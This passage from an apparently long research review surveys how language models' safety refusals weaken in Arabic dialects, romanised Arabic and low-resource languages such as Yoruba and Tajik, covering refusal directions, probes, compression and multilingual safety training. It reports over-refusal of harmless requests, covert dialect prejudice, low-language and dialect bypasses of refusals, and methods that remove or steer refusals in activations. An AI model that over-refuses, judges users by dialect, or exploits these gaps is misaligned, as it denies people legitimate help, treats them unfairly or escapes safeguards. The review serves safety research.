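Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) made a larger comparison in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*. They gave five models 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts in standard Arabic, then the same prompts in Egyptian, Levantine and romanised Arabic, an informal way of writing Arabic in Latin letters. Each cell shows the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts refused, in that order.

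| Model | Standard | Egyptian | Levantine | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 95 / 11 | 95 / 31 | 95 / 17 | 70 / 45 |
| Fanar 9B | 93 / 6 | 88 / 8 | 88 / 5 | 44 / 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94 / 16 | 87 / 25 | 89 / 22 | 84 / 50 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86 / 6 | 71 / 8 | 78 / 6 | 23 / 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89 / 4 | 74 / 8 | 77 / 6 | 30 / 8 |

On average, the models refused 91% of harmful prompts in standard Arabic, 83% in Egyptian and 85% in Levantine. These drops are moderate, like those in Nigerian Pidgin, and vary by model. ALLaM refused as many harmful prompts in Egyptian as in standard Arabic but nearly three times as many harmless ones, which a test with only harmful prompts would not have shown.

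Adding artificial noise to Standard Arabic lowered the refusal rate about as much as using the dialects did, to an average of 84%. This suggests that unfamiliar spelling accounts for much of the drop, and that features specific to Egyptian or Levantine Arabic may not be involved.

Romanised Arabic did far more damage, making both the smaller Qwen model and Llama worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Qwen's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell to 23%, while Llama still refused most harmful prompts but also refused half of the harmless ones.

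Software produced all the rewritten prompts, and reviewers found only 22 of 30 romanised samples natural or mostly natural, compared with 27 of 30 in each dialect. The automatic judge was also less reliable on romanised Arabic, where it agreed with human reviewers on 77.5% of answers, compared with 90% or more in standard Arabic and the two dialects. Across all the forms of Arabic, people examined 44 answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt and found only 25 of them harmful. The rest were partial refusals, confused replies and harmless redirections.

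Haq and Saldías claim a stronger effect in English, a "dialect jailbreak" that nearly eliminates refusals. They asked Gemma 3 12B to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia on sensitive subjects such as religion and politics. In some versions, the user stated an identity, such as being a Black man. In others, only the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

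Gemma failed to complete 630 sentences for users who said they were Black, but only 116 when the instruction was in African American English with no stated identity. Because these versions differ in both dialect and stated identity, comparing them does not isolate the effect of dialect. In standard English with no stated identity, the model failed 95 times, slightly fewer than in African American English, but the difference could be due to chance. In Singlish, it failed 16 times. These counts exclude explicit refusals, of which there were only 38 across all versions. Most of the failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is a reasonable reply to half a sentence. The experiment shows that stating an identity can change a model's behaviour, but it offers little evidence that dialect disables refusals.

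### Prejudice that appears only in dialect

The best-known evidence about dialect concerns fairness. Haq and Saldías summarise *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, Nature, 2024) as finding that models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied the speaker's race. The gap was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

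Those models are now several generations old, but the result remains a clear example of trained behaviour that did not extend to a dialect. The models had learned from human feedback what to say about Black people, but they did not apply this to text that merely sounded as if a Black speaker had written it.

Scarce dialect data may not be the main reason. The two conditions also differ in whether the text mentions race. Haq and Saldías describe a study by Bai and colleagues in which models that showed little bias on standard tests still made biased associations about race, gender, health and religion when tested indirectly. Training may therefore have suppressed open statements of prejudice but not indirect ones, in any variety of English. To separate the two explanations, researchers could signal race in standard English, for instance through names, and compare the results with those for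 dialect.

Later work supports parts of the finding without repeating the experiment. Mire and colleagues found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on average with African American English and often preferred standard text. Chatbots trained with such reward models could learn this preference. In the Wikipedia experiment, answers to instructions in African American English were only slightly more negative about their subjects than answers to standard English, by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, this score measures the tone towards the subject of the answer, not the model's judgement of the person writing the instruction.

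### Changing the model, then testing the dialect

The studies discussed so far changed the input from the standard variety to a dialect. A few others changed the model instead and compared how this affected output quality in each variety.

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) pruned and quantised Llama 2 and a chatbot built on it. The original models predicted African American English less well than standard English, and the paper concludes that compression maintained this bias. It doesn't report that compression created a new bias.

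Further training gives similar results. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining three models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, then trained them to follow instructions. They tested the models at each stage on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on VALUE, which rewrites the GLUE inputs in African American English. The table shows scores before the extra pretraining, after it, and after instruction training.

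| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 → 59.1 → 64.0 | 56.1 → 50.3 → 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 → 46.6 → 49.3 | 43.2 → 38.8 → 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 → 50.6 → 50.8 | 52.8 → 42.3 → 43.7 |

The extra pretraining lowered every score, but in all three models it lowered standard English scores more, both in points and in log-odds. By the end, Qwen and Llama scored higher on the dialect than they had at the start and lower on standard English. The dialect started well behind in every model, so it showed a large baseline gap but no extra fragility. This result needs caution because most GLUE tasks have only two possible answers, so some of the dialect scores were already close to guessing and could not fall much. The training text also contained many non-standard varieties, which may have protected the dialect in a way that ordinary company documents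 would not.

Srivastava and Chiang used mostly standard text instead. They continued training Llama 2 7B on German, Italian and Arabic web pages, then tested simple classifiers that used the model's internal activations for tasks such as recognising what a user wants. Training on unaltered web pages raised dialect scores by an average of 2.8 points, and adding random spelling errors to the pages raised them by 4.3. Across all versions of the training, dialects gained 3.0 points and the standard varieties 0.8. Dialects had more room to improve, but there is no sign in these results that training on the standard language makes a model worse at dialects.

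For refusals, the closest experiment tests whether an improvement spreads to other forms of the language. Zbib and colleagues used translations into standard Arabic to train their five models to refuse more harmful requests, then measured the effect on a large set of mostly standard Arabic prompts and on the romanised prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused before and after this training.

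| Model | Mostly standard Arabic | Romanised Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2 → 92.3 | 70.0 → 74.8 |
| Fanar 9B | 74.7 → 90.0 | 43.8 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6 → 92.8 | 83.8 → 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.1 → 92.8 | 22.9 → 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9 → 92.4 | 30.0 → 43.3 |

Refusals rose in romanised Arabic in all five models, but the gain in log-odds was only 34% to 37% of the gain in standard Arabic. The two sets contain different prompts, and the judge's errors probably make the difference look larger than it is. If a judge errs equally in both directions, a true rise of 10 points would appear as 5.5 points at 77.5% accuracy and 8 points at 90%.

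No published study appears to have tested whether compressing a chatbot, or fine-tuning it on harmless data, damages its refusals more in a dialect than in the standard language. Zbib and colleagues already have matched prompts in five forms of Arabic and refusal rates for the unaltered models. A first test could run the same prompts through 4-bit copies of those models and compare the refusal rates, though people would need to check the romanised answers.

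## Where refusal fails inside the model

To refuse a harmful request in Tajik, a model has to understand the request, represent it internally as harmful, turn that representation into a decision to refuse, and write the refusal. Failures at different steps can look the same in the model's output, so researchers examine its activations to find out which step failed. Which step fails also affects how fragile refusals should be under compression or fine-tuning.

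### Understanding the request

Small models often fail to understand the request, as Nawal and colleagues found when they asked models to summarise each one in English. The four commercial models did much better and stated the goal of 73.5% of the harmful requests in Igbo and 91% to 95% in Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Yet they were also more likely to open a harmful web page in each of these languages than in English, so misunderstanding is not the whole explanation.

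GPT-4.1 can classify a request as harmful and still act on it, and it did so much more often in Igbo than in English. When it only had to classify requests, it labelled 92.2% of the Igbo ones harmful, but when it could open web pages, it opened them for 88.5% of the same requests. The English figures were 99.7% and 46.3%. However, the classification test prompted the model to judge harm, and it may not make the same judgement unprompted.

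Nawal and colleagues also translated the Igbo requests back into English before giving them to the commercial models. The models then opened the page for 50.0% of requests, compared with 73.3% in Igbo and 39.1% in the original English. Translating back therefore removed about two-thirds of the gap between Igbo and the original English. Errors from translating twice may account for some of the rest.

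### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model holds a list of several thousand activations for every token. To find the *refusal direction*, researchers choose one layer and one token near the end of the prompt, average the activations there over many harmful prompts, and do the same for harmless prompts. They then subtract:

refusal direction = harmful average − harmless average

If a model had only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the direction would be their difference, (4, 0), because only the first activation distinguishes the two groups. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along this direction. Strengthening the direction inside a model makes it refuse more, even when prompts are harmless, and weakening it makes the model refuse less, so the direction helps cause refusals.

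Three measures appear in this research:

- **Cosine similarity** compares the directions of two languages. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
- **AUC** is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one in the same language. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **The silhouette score** compares a prompt's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the other group, b. It is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over all prompts. It approaches 1 for tight, distant groups and 0 for overlapping ones.

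The silhouette score can be low even when harmful prompts are easy to identify. Suppose activations vary randomly in 100 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages for harmful and harmless prompts differ by 4 in just one of them. The silhouette score is only about 0.04, because random variation in the other 99 dimensions accounts for most of the distance between prompts. But ranking prompts by that one dimension places a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.8% of the time.

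AUC has a different limitation, because it can stay the same when all the scores in a language drop. Suppose a model refuses any prompt scoring above 6. In English, harmful prompts score about 10 and harmless ones about 2. In language A, they score about 5 and 1. A threshold of 3 would separate the two groups in language A, but the model would refuse almost none of the harmful prompts.

### A shared direction, with exceptions

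*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared refusal directions across 14 languages using machine-translated prompts and found them roughly parallel. A direction calculated from English, German, Chinese or Thai prompts could raise or lower refusals in nearly all the other languages.

Three models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, but with at most 29% in any other language tested. Strengthening the English refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from about 57% to 28% in Yoruba.

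Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. Harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones. The silhouette scores, which measure separation, only partly support this explanation. English scored highest in every model, but Yoruba scored higher than German in two of the three (0.32 against 0.22 in Llama 3.1 8B), even though the models refused far more often in German.

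Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three more languages. In the table, the last column shows compliance after strengthening the English direction.

| Language | Resource class | Silhouette score | Compliance | Compliance, direction strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 0.356 | 4.9% | – |
| Belarusian | 3 | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 0.085 | 61.5% | – |
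| Bashkir | 1 | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | 1 | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |

Strengthening the English direction restored nearly all the missing refusals in Belarusian but only about half in Bashkir and Tajik. The restored refusals do not show that the model had recognised the harm, because strengthening the direction raises every prompt's score. The model may also have begun refusing harmless Tajik requests, but these results cover only harmful prompts.

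The compliance rates include every answer that was not a refusal, even unintelligible ones. In Belarusian, attacks succeeded 16% of the time, well below the compliance rate.

An intervention using the direction calculated from Tajik raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, so that direction must contain some information relevant to refusal. Ivanova's conclusion that directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik do not reliably affect refusals in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik. How closely these directions match the English one also depends on the layer. At layer 30, which Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir direction was at right angles to the English one, but the two lined up better around layers 35 to 40. For Tajik, the best match was around layers 20 to 25.

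The method may also work poorly in these languages. Wang and colleagues' procedure, which Ivanova followed, discards harmful prompts that the model shows no tendency to refuse. If the model refuses 8% of harmful prompts in a language, few prompts may be left to average.

### Harm that is readable but does not lead to refusal

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* argues that models represent harm in low-resource languages but often fail to act on it. It extended Wang and colleagues' prompts to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl. The low-resource languages, each with a share below 0.1%, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused.

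| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

The paper then calculated one direction from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in every language. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all, even where a model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful prompts. But harmful prompts in the low-resource languages had lower scores on average, as in the invented example of language A.

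If the main problem is a threshold set too high for these languages, adjusting it should help. The paper trained a small classifier on the models' activations and set its threshold for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. The system strengthened the direction when the classifier flagged a prompt as harmful and suppressed it otherwise. This raised the average refusal rate for harmful prompts in low-resource languages from 43.9% to 67.2%. The rate for harmless prompts also rose, from 9.9% to 12.7%.

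In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of the remaining failures. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model still didn't refuse after the direction was strengthened. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types. A better threshold would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen.

The clearest example is Qwen in Amharic. The classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts, but Qwen failed to refuse most of the flagged prompts, even with the direction strengthened. Qwen may have been unable to write an intelligible refusal in Amharic, and the automatic judge counted garbled answers as failures to refuse.

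The averages also hide cases where a model refused harmful and harmless requests at similar rates. Without any intervention, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones in Amharic. In Yoruba, the rates were 43.5% and 39.8%. The model was refusing almost indiscriminately in Yoruba, so the 43.5% rate does not show that its safeguard was partly working.

Refusal rates depend heavily on the scoring. For the same Yoruba prompts and Qwen model, Wang and colleagues' compliance figure implies a refusal rate of 26%, compared with 43.5% in this study. In Korean, Llama's refusal rate was 71% in their study and 50.5% in this one. The two studies used different automatic judges and may have allowed answers of different lengths. Both studies found a gap between high-resource and low-resource languages, but a single language's refusal rate could easily be off by 20 points.

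### How far the findings conflict

Harmfulness could still be readable from the model's activations despite Ivanova's low silhouette scores, because random variation in other dimensions can hide one that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The two studies also share only English and Yoruba among Ivanova's five languages and the other study's 23.

The choice of harmless prompts may explain more of the disagreement. In the 23-language study, they were ordinary instructions on unrelated subjects. A classifier could therefore separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones by topic or wording, such as a mention of weapons, without detecting whether a request was harmful.

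In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) made the test harder by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar structure and length. One pair asked for a letter inciting violence towards a group and a letter encouraging peace towards it. For each of 18 languages, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns the combination of activations that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In all three models, AUC was at least 0.85 in languages with moderate or large amounts of data, such as Hindi and Indonesian. In Yoruba and Zulu, it fell almost to chance in the later layers.

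A probe can pick up information that a single average direction misses, so this failure is fairly strong evidence that the models barely represented the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts in Yoruba and Zulu. Machine translation may also have blurred that distinction, since the two kinds of prompt differ by only one phrase. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that models usually recognise harm in the middle group of languages but do not register it strongly enough to refuse, while in the lowest group recognition fails. This account fits most of the evidence better than a single explanation for all low-resource languages.

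One conflict remains. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They measured how much of the English direction remains in another language's direction:

share retained = (r_A · r_English) / (r_English · r_English)

Here r_A and r_English are the directions for language A and English. If r_English is (4, 0) and r_A is (1, 3), the share is 4/16, or 25%. The share is small if the two directions point different ways or if r_A is short.

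The table shows the share retained for literal translations of the harmful prompts.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. A negative share means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction, so that direction should not separate the two groups well in that language. Yet *Low-Resource Safety Failures* reports good separation in Swahili and Amharic for a Qwen2.5 model of about the same size, at almost the same layer.

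Both studies scored prompts with an average direction, so the difference between probes and average directions can't explain this. However, the studies used different prompts, and one used English alone while the other pooled ten languages. Running both sets of prompts through the same model would show which difference matters.

Oppong and colleagues also trained probes on English, and the results sometimes conflicted with the direction. In Mistral, a probe often classified harmful Swahili prompts as unsafe even though the Swahili direction pointed slightly away from the English one. The probe may have detected information about harm that the direction didn't capture, or it may have reacted to some other feature of Swahili text.

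Oppong and colleagues also rewrote the harmful prompts to suit local cultures. Within each language, the directions from the literal and rewritten versions were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. The team suggests that the models understand the concepts in both versions but fail to connect those concepts to safety behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the two versions of a prompt share a topic, and the model may represent that topic without representing the harm.

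The evidence also does not show cause and effect, as the researchers acknowledge. The models' tokenisers break Amharic into many fragments, which could distort its activations before the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Still, Mistral answered one harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so poor language ability does not explain every failure to refuse.

### From recognition to a written refusal

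In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) followed the signal further through Sarvam-30B, Sarvam AI's model for English and major Indian languages. They used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

The model represented harm in much the same way in every language, but more strongly in English. In a middle layer, the difference between its activations for harmful and harmless prompts pointed in nearly the same direction in English and the Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. This difference was about 1.5 to 1.7 times as large in English.

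Ifebi and colleagues found much less agreement between languages. Even in high-resource languages, the internal patterns that marked harm were 40 to 65 degrees from the English ones. A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees. They compared trained probes instead of averages, and probes can differ considerably even when the averages are similar.

Kompella and Mahajan then compared Sarvam's activations when it refused and when it complied. The difference grew towards the final layers and was almost at right angles to the signal for harm. Detecting harm and writing a refusal therefore rely on different internal signals.

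The harm signal still affects refusal. When the researchers strengthened it at every step of an answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had answered before (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%). It also refused 4% of harmless requests. With a random change of the same size, the model refused only about 13% of the harmful requests. Strengthening the signal in a single pass did not work, because the effect faded within about two layers.

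The last step may depend more on language. Sarvam-30B is a *mixture-of-experts* model. In most of its layers, it sends each token through only six of 128 small networks, called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in a layer whose use was most closely associated with harmful prompts. In the middle layer, English shared five to seven of these experts with each Indian language. In the last layer, it shared at most two, about as many as expected by chance. An unrelated model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same pattern.

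This could explain why a model detects that a Hindi request is harmful but still answers it. But the overlap is only a correlation, and the experiment did not test whether using the English experts for a Hindi request would restore the refusal.

Sarvam-30B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, mostly in English letters even when the request is in an Indian language, so other models may turn recognition into refusal differently. Because its developer trained it specifically on these languages, the results are weak evidence about Bashkir or Tajik.

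### What this implies for compression and fine-tuning

The closest test of compression was in English. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compressed Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in several ways and looked for the refusal direction again. A single direction still controlled refusals in all nine compressed versions. The layer or token position where it worked best changed in four of the five pruned versions and in none of the four quantised versions.

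Chhabra and Khalili link this movement to a loss of safety, but the connection is weak. One pruning method moved the direction in Llama 2 but raised compliance with plain harmful requests only from 16% to 17%. Another method also moved it and raised compliance to 60%.

No study appears to have repeated these internal measurements on a compressed or fine-tuned model in a low-resource language, so the predictions below are inferences.

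If a model doesn't represent harm in a language, compressing it can do little to weaken its recognition of harmful requests in that language. Its refusal rate should therefore change little, though unintelligible answers may become more common. Fine-tuning on harmless text in that language could still make the model comply with more harmful requests by improving its fluency, as Hawkins and colleagues suggested.

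If a model recognises harm but the signal is barely strong enough to cause refusal, a small change should undo many of its refusals. Gemma 2 refused 54.9% of harmful prompts in Burmese, and should therefore lose more refusals than Qwen2.5 in Amharic, which refused 4.4%.

Some indirect evidence supports this. In the 23-language study, the harmful prompts that models still failed to refuse after the repair were closer to the classifier's threshold than those the repair had fixed. The average distance was 0.28 against 0.55 in Gemma, with smaller differences in Qwen and Llama. But these distances come from the added classifier and may not match the margins of the model's own decisions.

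The Sarvam results suggest that damage could also be specific to a language. If harmful requests in Hindi depend on experts that English text rarely uses, English calibration data would provide little information about how to preserve those experts during quantisation. Damage to the shared recognition of harm, by contrast, should weaken refusals in every language. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) found that disabling neurons important for safety in both English and a lower-resource language sharply increased successful attacks in the latter. Some damage to English safety should therefore spread to other languages, as it did when Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data.

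Researchers could test this directly by measuring harm scores and refusals in one low-resource language before and after 4-bit quantisation. If refusals fell but the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts stayed the same, quantisation would have damaged the steps after the model recognises harm. A narrower gap would mean that quantisation had damaged recognition itself.

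## Is scarcity of training data the cause?

A language such as Amharic differs from English in several ways, any of which could weaken a model's learned behaviours in that language. Pretraining collections contain little Amharic, safety datasets contain almost none, and Amharic uses a different script. Adding more Amharic text would remove only some of these differences.

### Five candidate causes

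| Candidate cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Little pretraining text | Understanding, fluency and refusals are all weak, and ordinary text in the language improves all three |
| Little safety training in the language | The model understands harmful requests but doesn't refuse them, and safety training fixes this without more ordinary text |
| Script and tokenisation | Languages that split into more tokens do worse, even with the same amount of text |
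| English calibration data | Compression does less damage when the sample text includes the language |
| Distance from a well-covered relative | Catalan, which is close to Spanish, does better than an isolated language with as much text |

Tokenisation matters because developers choose a model's tokens before pretraining, usually with a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample. After tens of thousands of joins, common English words are single tokens, but few sequences in a rare script are frequent enough to be joined. The Amharic greeting *selam* has three characters in its own script, each three bytes long. A tokeniser with no joins for that script would split the word into nine tokens, and the model would have to work out its meaning from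 pieces that also occur in many unrelated words.

Even widely used languages can need more tokens than English for the same text. Lukauskas (2026), in *Lost in Compression*, compared token counts for the same passages in ten languages. Under one common tokeniser, the nine other languages needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tokens as English. Under Qwen2.5's tokeniser, Hindi needed almost 4.5 times as many.

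The five causes are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. A script splits into many tokens partly because the sample contained little of it, and a language with little text usually has little safety data too. Related languages add to the difficulty. Tajik is a variety of Persian, which has far more text, but a model may not benefit much from the relationship because Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet. Developers also rarely publish how much of each language they used. A model may have seen some text in a language its developer doesn't list, and Yong and colleagues note that such stray text in pretraining can help behaviour transfer between languages.

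### Correlations point both ways

Some correlations support the scarcity explanation. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the 24 official languages of the European Union, in which GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 tended to be easier to jailbreak in languages with fewer resources. Lemofouet and colleagues cite another 2024 study, which found that safety training mainly helped in languages well represented in pretraining.

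Other findings contradict the scarcity explanation. When Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, compliance tended to rise more in languages with a higher resource class. Llama 3.3 gave harmful answers more often in English than in translation. Losses from quantisation varied with a language's script and starting score, as well as with the amount of text. None of these comparisons held the other possible causes fixed, so they can't settle whether scarcity is the cause.

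### Same pretraining, different safety training

Experiments that change only the safety training are more informative. Krasnodębska and colleagues taught two Llama models to refuse harmful requests again, varying the languages of the training examples but not the pretraining. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully in six western European languages (including English) and in six Slavic and Baltic ones.

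| Safety training | 8B, western | 8B, Slavic and Baltic | 70B, western | 70B, Slavic and Baltic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's original | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Refusals removed | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Retrained on English | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Retrained on the six western languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Retrained on all twelve | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With refusals removed, the models gave harmful answers about equally often in both groups, so the gap in the developer's 8-billion-parameter version doesn't come from a difference in the ability to answer. That gap was 16.5 points after the developer's safety training but only 1.5 points after retraining on 2,889 English examples. The comparison favours the retrained model, because the test covered the same kinds of crime and styles of attack as the retraining data. Still, the amount of pretraining text did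 not by itself produce a large gap.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, refusals learned in English transferred less well. Adding safety data in the five other western languages lowered the Slavic and Baltic rate from 9.1% to 5.2%, and then adding data in the Slavic and Baltic languages lowered it to 0.8%. Each step also increased the number of examples, but the last step only doubled it while cutting the rate by 85%. Safety data in a language, or in its close relatives, seems to have helped that model directly.

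The language of the refusals used in training also matters. When the team trained separate copies of the smaller model on one language each, English led to the lowest rates of harmful answers across languages, and Latvian and Lithuanian led to the highest. A model may generalise better from refusals in a language it has already learned well. But all twelve languages have far more text than Yoruba or Tajik, so these results can't show what happens when a model has barely learned the language.

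### Safety training with templates

Neuwinger and colleagues covered many more languages by working around the refusals that block automatic translation. A language model first removes the words that make an English request harmful and leaves labelled gaps, such as "illicit substance". The remaining text is harmless, so the model will translate it. The gaps are then filled directly in the new language, and other models check the result.

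Each template can be filled with three kinds of terms. Harmful terms recreate the original intent, and harmless terms produce an ordinary question that a model should answer. The third kind refers to local groups, events or institutions, which a translation from English would miss. Each original request has up to three wordings per language, and each wording is filled in about five ways.

The team expanded 2,000 harmful English requests into 44 languages for training. Their test requests cover 60 languages, 16 of which were not in the safety training. The models first learned from a mix of about 10% refusals, 16% answers to harmless requests from the new data and 74% general instructions. They then learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. Most of these comparisons rewarded answering a harmless request instead of refusing it.

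The table shows percentages before and after both stages. The over-refusal figures are averages of the rates the paper gives for each language. All four columns exclude English.

| Model | Harmful answers, 43 trained languages | Harmful answers, 16 held-out languages | Over-refusal, trained | Over-refusal, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 | 11.4 → 6.5 | 6.9 → 5.7 |
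| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 2.6 → 22.1 | 2.3 → 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 | 4.6 → 4.8 | 4.0 → 6.8 |

Harmful answers fell to between 2% and 3.3% in the held-out languages, for which the models had received no safety data. This was within about a percentage point of the rate in the trained languages, so safety data in each language is not strictly necessary. Over-refusal also fell in Apertus, so its gain did not come from refusing indiscriminately. Much of Olmo's gain may have, because the model began to refuse 14% of harmless requests in the held-out languages and 22% in the trained ones.

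Some held-out languages have close relatives in the training set, which could explain part of the transfer. Bosnian is close to Croatian, for example, Catalan to Spanish, and Urdu to Hindi. But refusals also transferred to Basque and Georgian, even though neither has a close relative in the training set and Georgian has its own script. In Llama, harmful answers fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian. Apertus improved about as much in both languages as it did in Catalan.

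After training, Apertus still gave harmful answers to 6.9% of requests in Hausa and 9.7% in Zulu, two African languages held out of the training set. The other 14 held-out languages averaged 1.4%, so Hausa and Zulu account for most of the remaining difference from the trained languages. Rates in Yoruba, Swahili and Amharic, which were in the training set, fell to between 1.2% and 1.4%. This contrast suggests that safety data in a language still helps when the model knows that language poorly, though the comparison covers only five languages. The Zulu result also counts against the idea that training on a related language is enough, since Swahili belongs to the same family.

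A model that gives few harmful answers may also refuse too many harmless requests. Apertus refused none of the harmless requests in Yoruba before training and 27.3% of them afterwards. Olmo's rate of refusing harmless requests in Swahili rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Both models refused more often after training, but their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones did not improve as much. Some of the refusals may have been reasonable, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless only 65% of the time. In Amharic, which was in the training set, Olmo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, perhaps because it became better at writing Amharic and could give harmful answers that it couldn't before.

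The training also lowered Llama's score on school mathematics from 84.0% to 68.5% and its general-knowledge score from 72.0% to 63.6%. Apertus kept its general knowledge but lost 12 points in mathematics. Other automatic judges agreed with the main one on only 71% to 74% of a sample of answers to harmful requests, but by every judge's ratings, Apertus and Llama gave fewer harmful answers after training.

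Neuwinger and colleagues did not report a version trained only on English templates, so the experiment can't show how many of the 44 languages were needed. One of their side tests suggests that a narrower set of languages can be enough. They ran MultiJail on a public copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained on Krasnodębska and colleagues' European refusal data. Harmful answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese fell from an average of 4.3% to 0.0%. But every preferred answer in the European data is a refusal, so this copy may also refuse harmless requests.

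### Transferring refusals without new answers

A model's safety behaviour in a language can sometimes be improved without example refusals written in that language. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supplements ordinary English safety training with a penalty that pushes the model to represent translations of the same prompt in the same way. The method needs translated prompts, but all the example answers can stay in English.

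For each prompt, the method takes the model's activations at the last token in every language, passes them through a small trainable layer and scales each result to length 1. It then measures how nearly these arrows point the same way, using singular values, which describe how much of a set of arrows lies along each of several independent directions. If σ₁ is the largest singular value, the penalty is

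−log [exp(σ₁/τ) / (exp(σ₁/τ) + exp(σ₂/τ) + …)]

where τ controls how sharply the penalty responds. With two languages and τ = 1, two arrows at right angles have singular values of 1 and 1, giving a penalty of 0.69. Two identical arrows have singular values of 1.41 and 0, giving 0.22. Training therefore pulls the two languages together.

The table shows the percentage of safe answers to harmful requests.

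| Model and training | English | Bengali | Urdu | Pashto | Kurdish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 93 | 53 | 34 | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| English safety training | 99 | 71 | 51 | 30 | 17 | 7 |
| The same, with the penalty | 99 | 95 | 93 | 91 | 97 | 93 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 96 | 92 | 94 | 41 | 19 | 94 |
| English safety training | 95 | 92 | 93 | 49 | 17 | 91 |
| The same, with the penalty | 98 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 95 | 96 |

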